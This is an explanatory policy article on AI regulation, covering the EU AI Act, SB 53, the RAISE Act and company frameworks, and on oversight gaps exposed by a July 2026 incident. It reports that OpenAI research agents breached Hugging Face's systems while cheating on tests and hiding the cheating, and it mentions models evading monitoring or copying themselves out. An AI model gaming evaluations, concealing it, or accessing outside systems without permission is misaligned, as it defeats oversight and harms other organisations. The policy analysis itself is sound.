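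"Adequate" is vague, so the EU also has a code of practice, published in July 2025, that companies can follow to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must name the attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders, as well as outsiders who do not work for a state. This level of security is roughly RAND's SL3. The code also covers models that try to copy themselves out or sabotage work, and its measures include sandboxes. It requires red-teaming, as well as outside security reviews if a company lacks the expertise to do its own.

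The Act is less clear about internal use. It covers risks from development, but its duties depend on a company placing the model on the EU market. Its explanatory text also excludes some models used only for internal processes. The research model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI did not intend to release, might therefore fall outside the Act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is more explicit. A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it protects unreleased weights and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use, every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. Each violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million.

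SB 53 does not set a minimum level of security or a catch rate for monitors. A company has to describe how it uses outsiders to assess its safeguards, but the law does not require an independent audit. Companies must report stolen weights or loss of control of a model only if it leads to death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. It's debatable whether the July attack would have to be reported, because nobody was hurt and the agents were mostly trying to fool an automatic scorer.

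New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, resembles SB 53 but has a shorter reporting deadline. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027.

The deadlines start when a company learns of an incident. OpenAI concluded on July 20 that its agents were probably responsible for the breach at Hugging Face.

| Rule, if it had applied to the July attack | Time allowed | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | July 23 |
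| EU code of practice, for a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | July 25 |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days | August 4 |

OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on July 21, before all three deadlines. But none of them would have shortened the nine days between the first leak and OpenAI's discovery of its own role. A company with poor monitoring learns of fewer incidents and so has fewer to report. The reports go to authorities, which may keep them confidential, so they do little to inform the public directly.

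US federal rules are mostly voluntary. A June 2026 executive order called for a framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, without requiring a licence. An October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argues that the government's actions since the order amount to licensing in practice. Either way, access shortly before release comes too late to address risks from a model's internal use. Anthropic has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

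Older laws may also apply. On September 29, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law over the Hugging Face attack. It wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from accessing other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*).

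### What companies have promised

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes two levels of dangerous capability. A model rated "High" needs safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. If a model is rated Critical for hacking, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard.

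That promise is now being tested because OpenAI rates both Astra models Critical for hacking. Under the framework, an internal group reviews the safeguards and advises OpenAI's leadership, which decides whether they are sufficient. OpenAI announced monitoring and isolation measures in August, but outsiders have no independent finding that these measures meet the standard.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework recommends security levels based on RAND's and extends safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. The company now commits to regular risk reports and publishes a roadmap of safety goals, but it dropped its earlier promise to pause unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind. The roadmap's goals, such as isolated networks, are not firm commitments.

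SB 53 gives these promises some legal force by requiring developers to follow the frameworks they publish. A company can still change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law may also encourage companies to promise less, since a vague commitment is harder to break.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Internal use | Proof that safeguards work |
|---|---|---|---|
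| EU AI Act | Binding | Covers development, but perhaps not models that stay inside the company | Requires tests of models and "adequate" security, with no fixed measure |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Covers security before release | Requires red-teaming and, in some cases, outside review |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Explicitly covered | None beyond the company's own account |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | Similar to SB 53 | Similar to SB 53 |
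| US federal framework | Voluntary | Mainly concerns release | No public standard |
| OpenAI's framework | The company's own policy | Covered at the Critical level | OpenAI judges its own safeguards |

### The Senate hearing and the missing investigator

On September 30, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the Hugging Face attack, patterns of risk across the industry and ways to anticipate future incidents. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) argued that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. He said the attack grew out of a larger effort by the agents to cheat on their tests and hide the cheating.

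The subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said it had also invited Altman, who declined to appear. The senators therefore heard about the attack from an organisation that had seen the evidence only because OpenAI allowed it to. Senator Andy Kim worried that many other incidents may never become public. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had raised the same concern in July, citing an OpenAI employee who told TIME that related incidents had "been happening for a while" inside the company.

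Liu reports that the witnesses proposed different remedies. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, recommended independent evaluations throughout development and stronger monitoring during training and testing. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, urged lawmakers to consider strict liability when AI agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, so that victims would not have to prove intent or carelessness. Liability would give companies a reason to invest in containment without regulators having to specify how. But it works only if somebody can trace the harm to a company, and in July OpenAI and Hugging Face needed nine days and both companies' records to do that.

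Some senators feared that stricter rules would help China overtake the United States. Senator Ruben Gallego doubted this because he thought the Chinese government, which heavily restricts the internet, was unlikely to tolerate uncontrolled AI agents.

Two experts quoted by Common Dreams point out that no US agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate such incidents. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony, examine the systems involved and bring in groups such as METR. Such a body would address the main weakness of the current arrangements more directly than longer visits would. METR takes no fees from the companies it assesses, and its *Updates* page records about $71 million in funding commitments over six months, but this funding doesn't give it access to a company that refuses to let it in.
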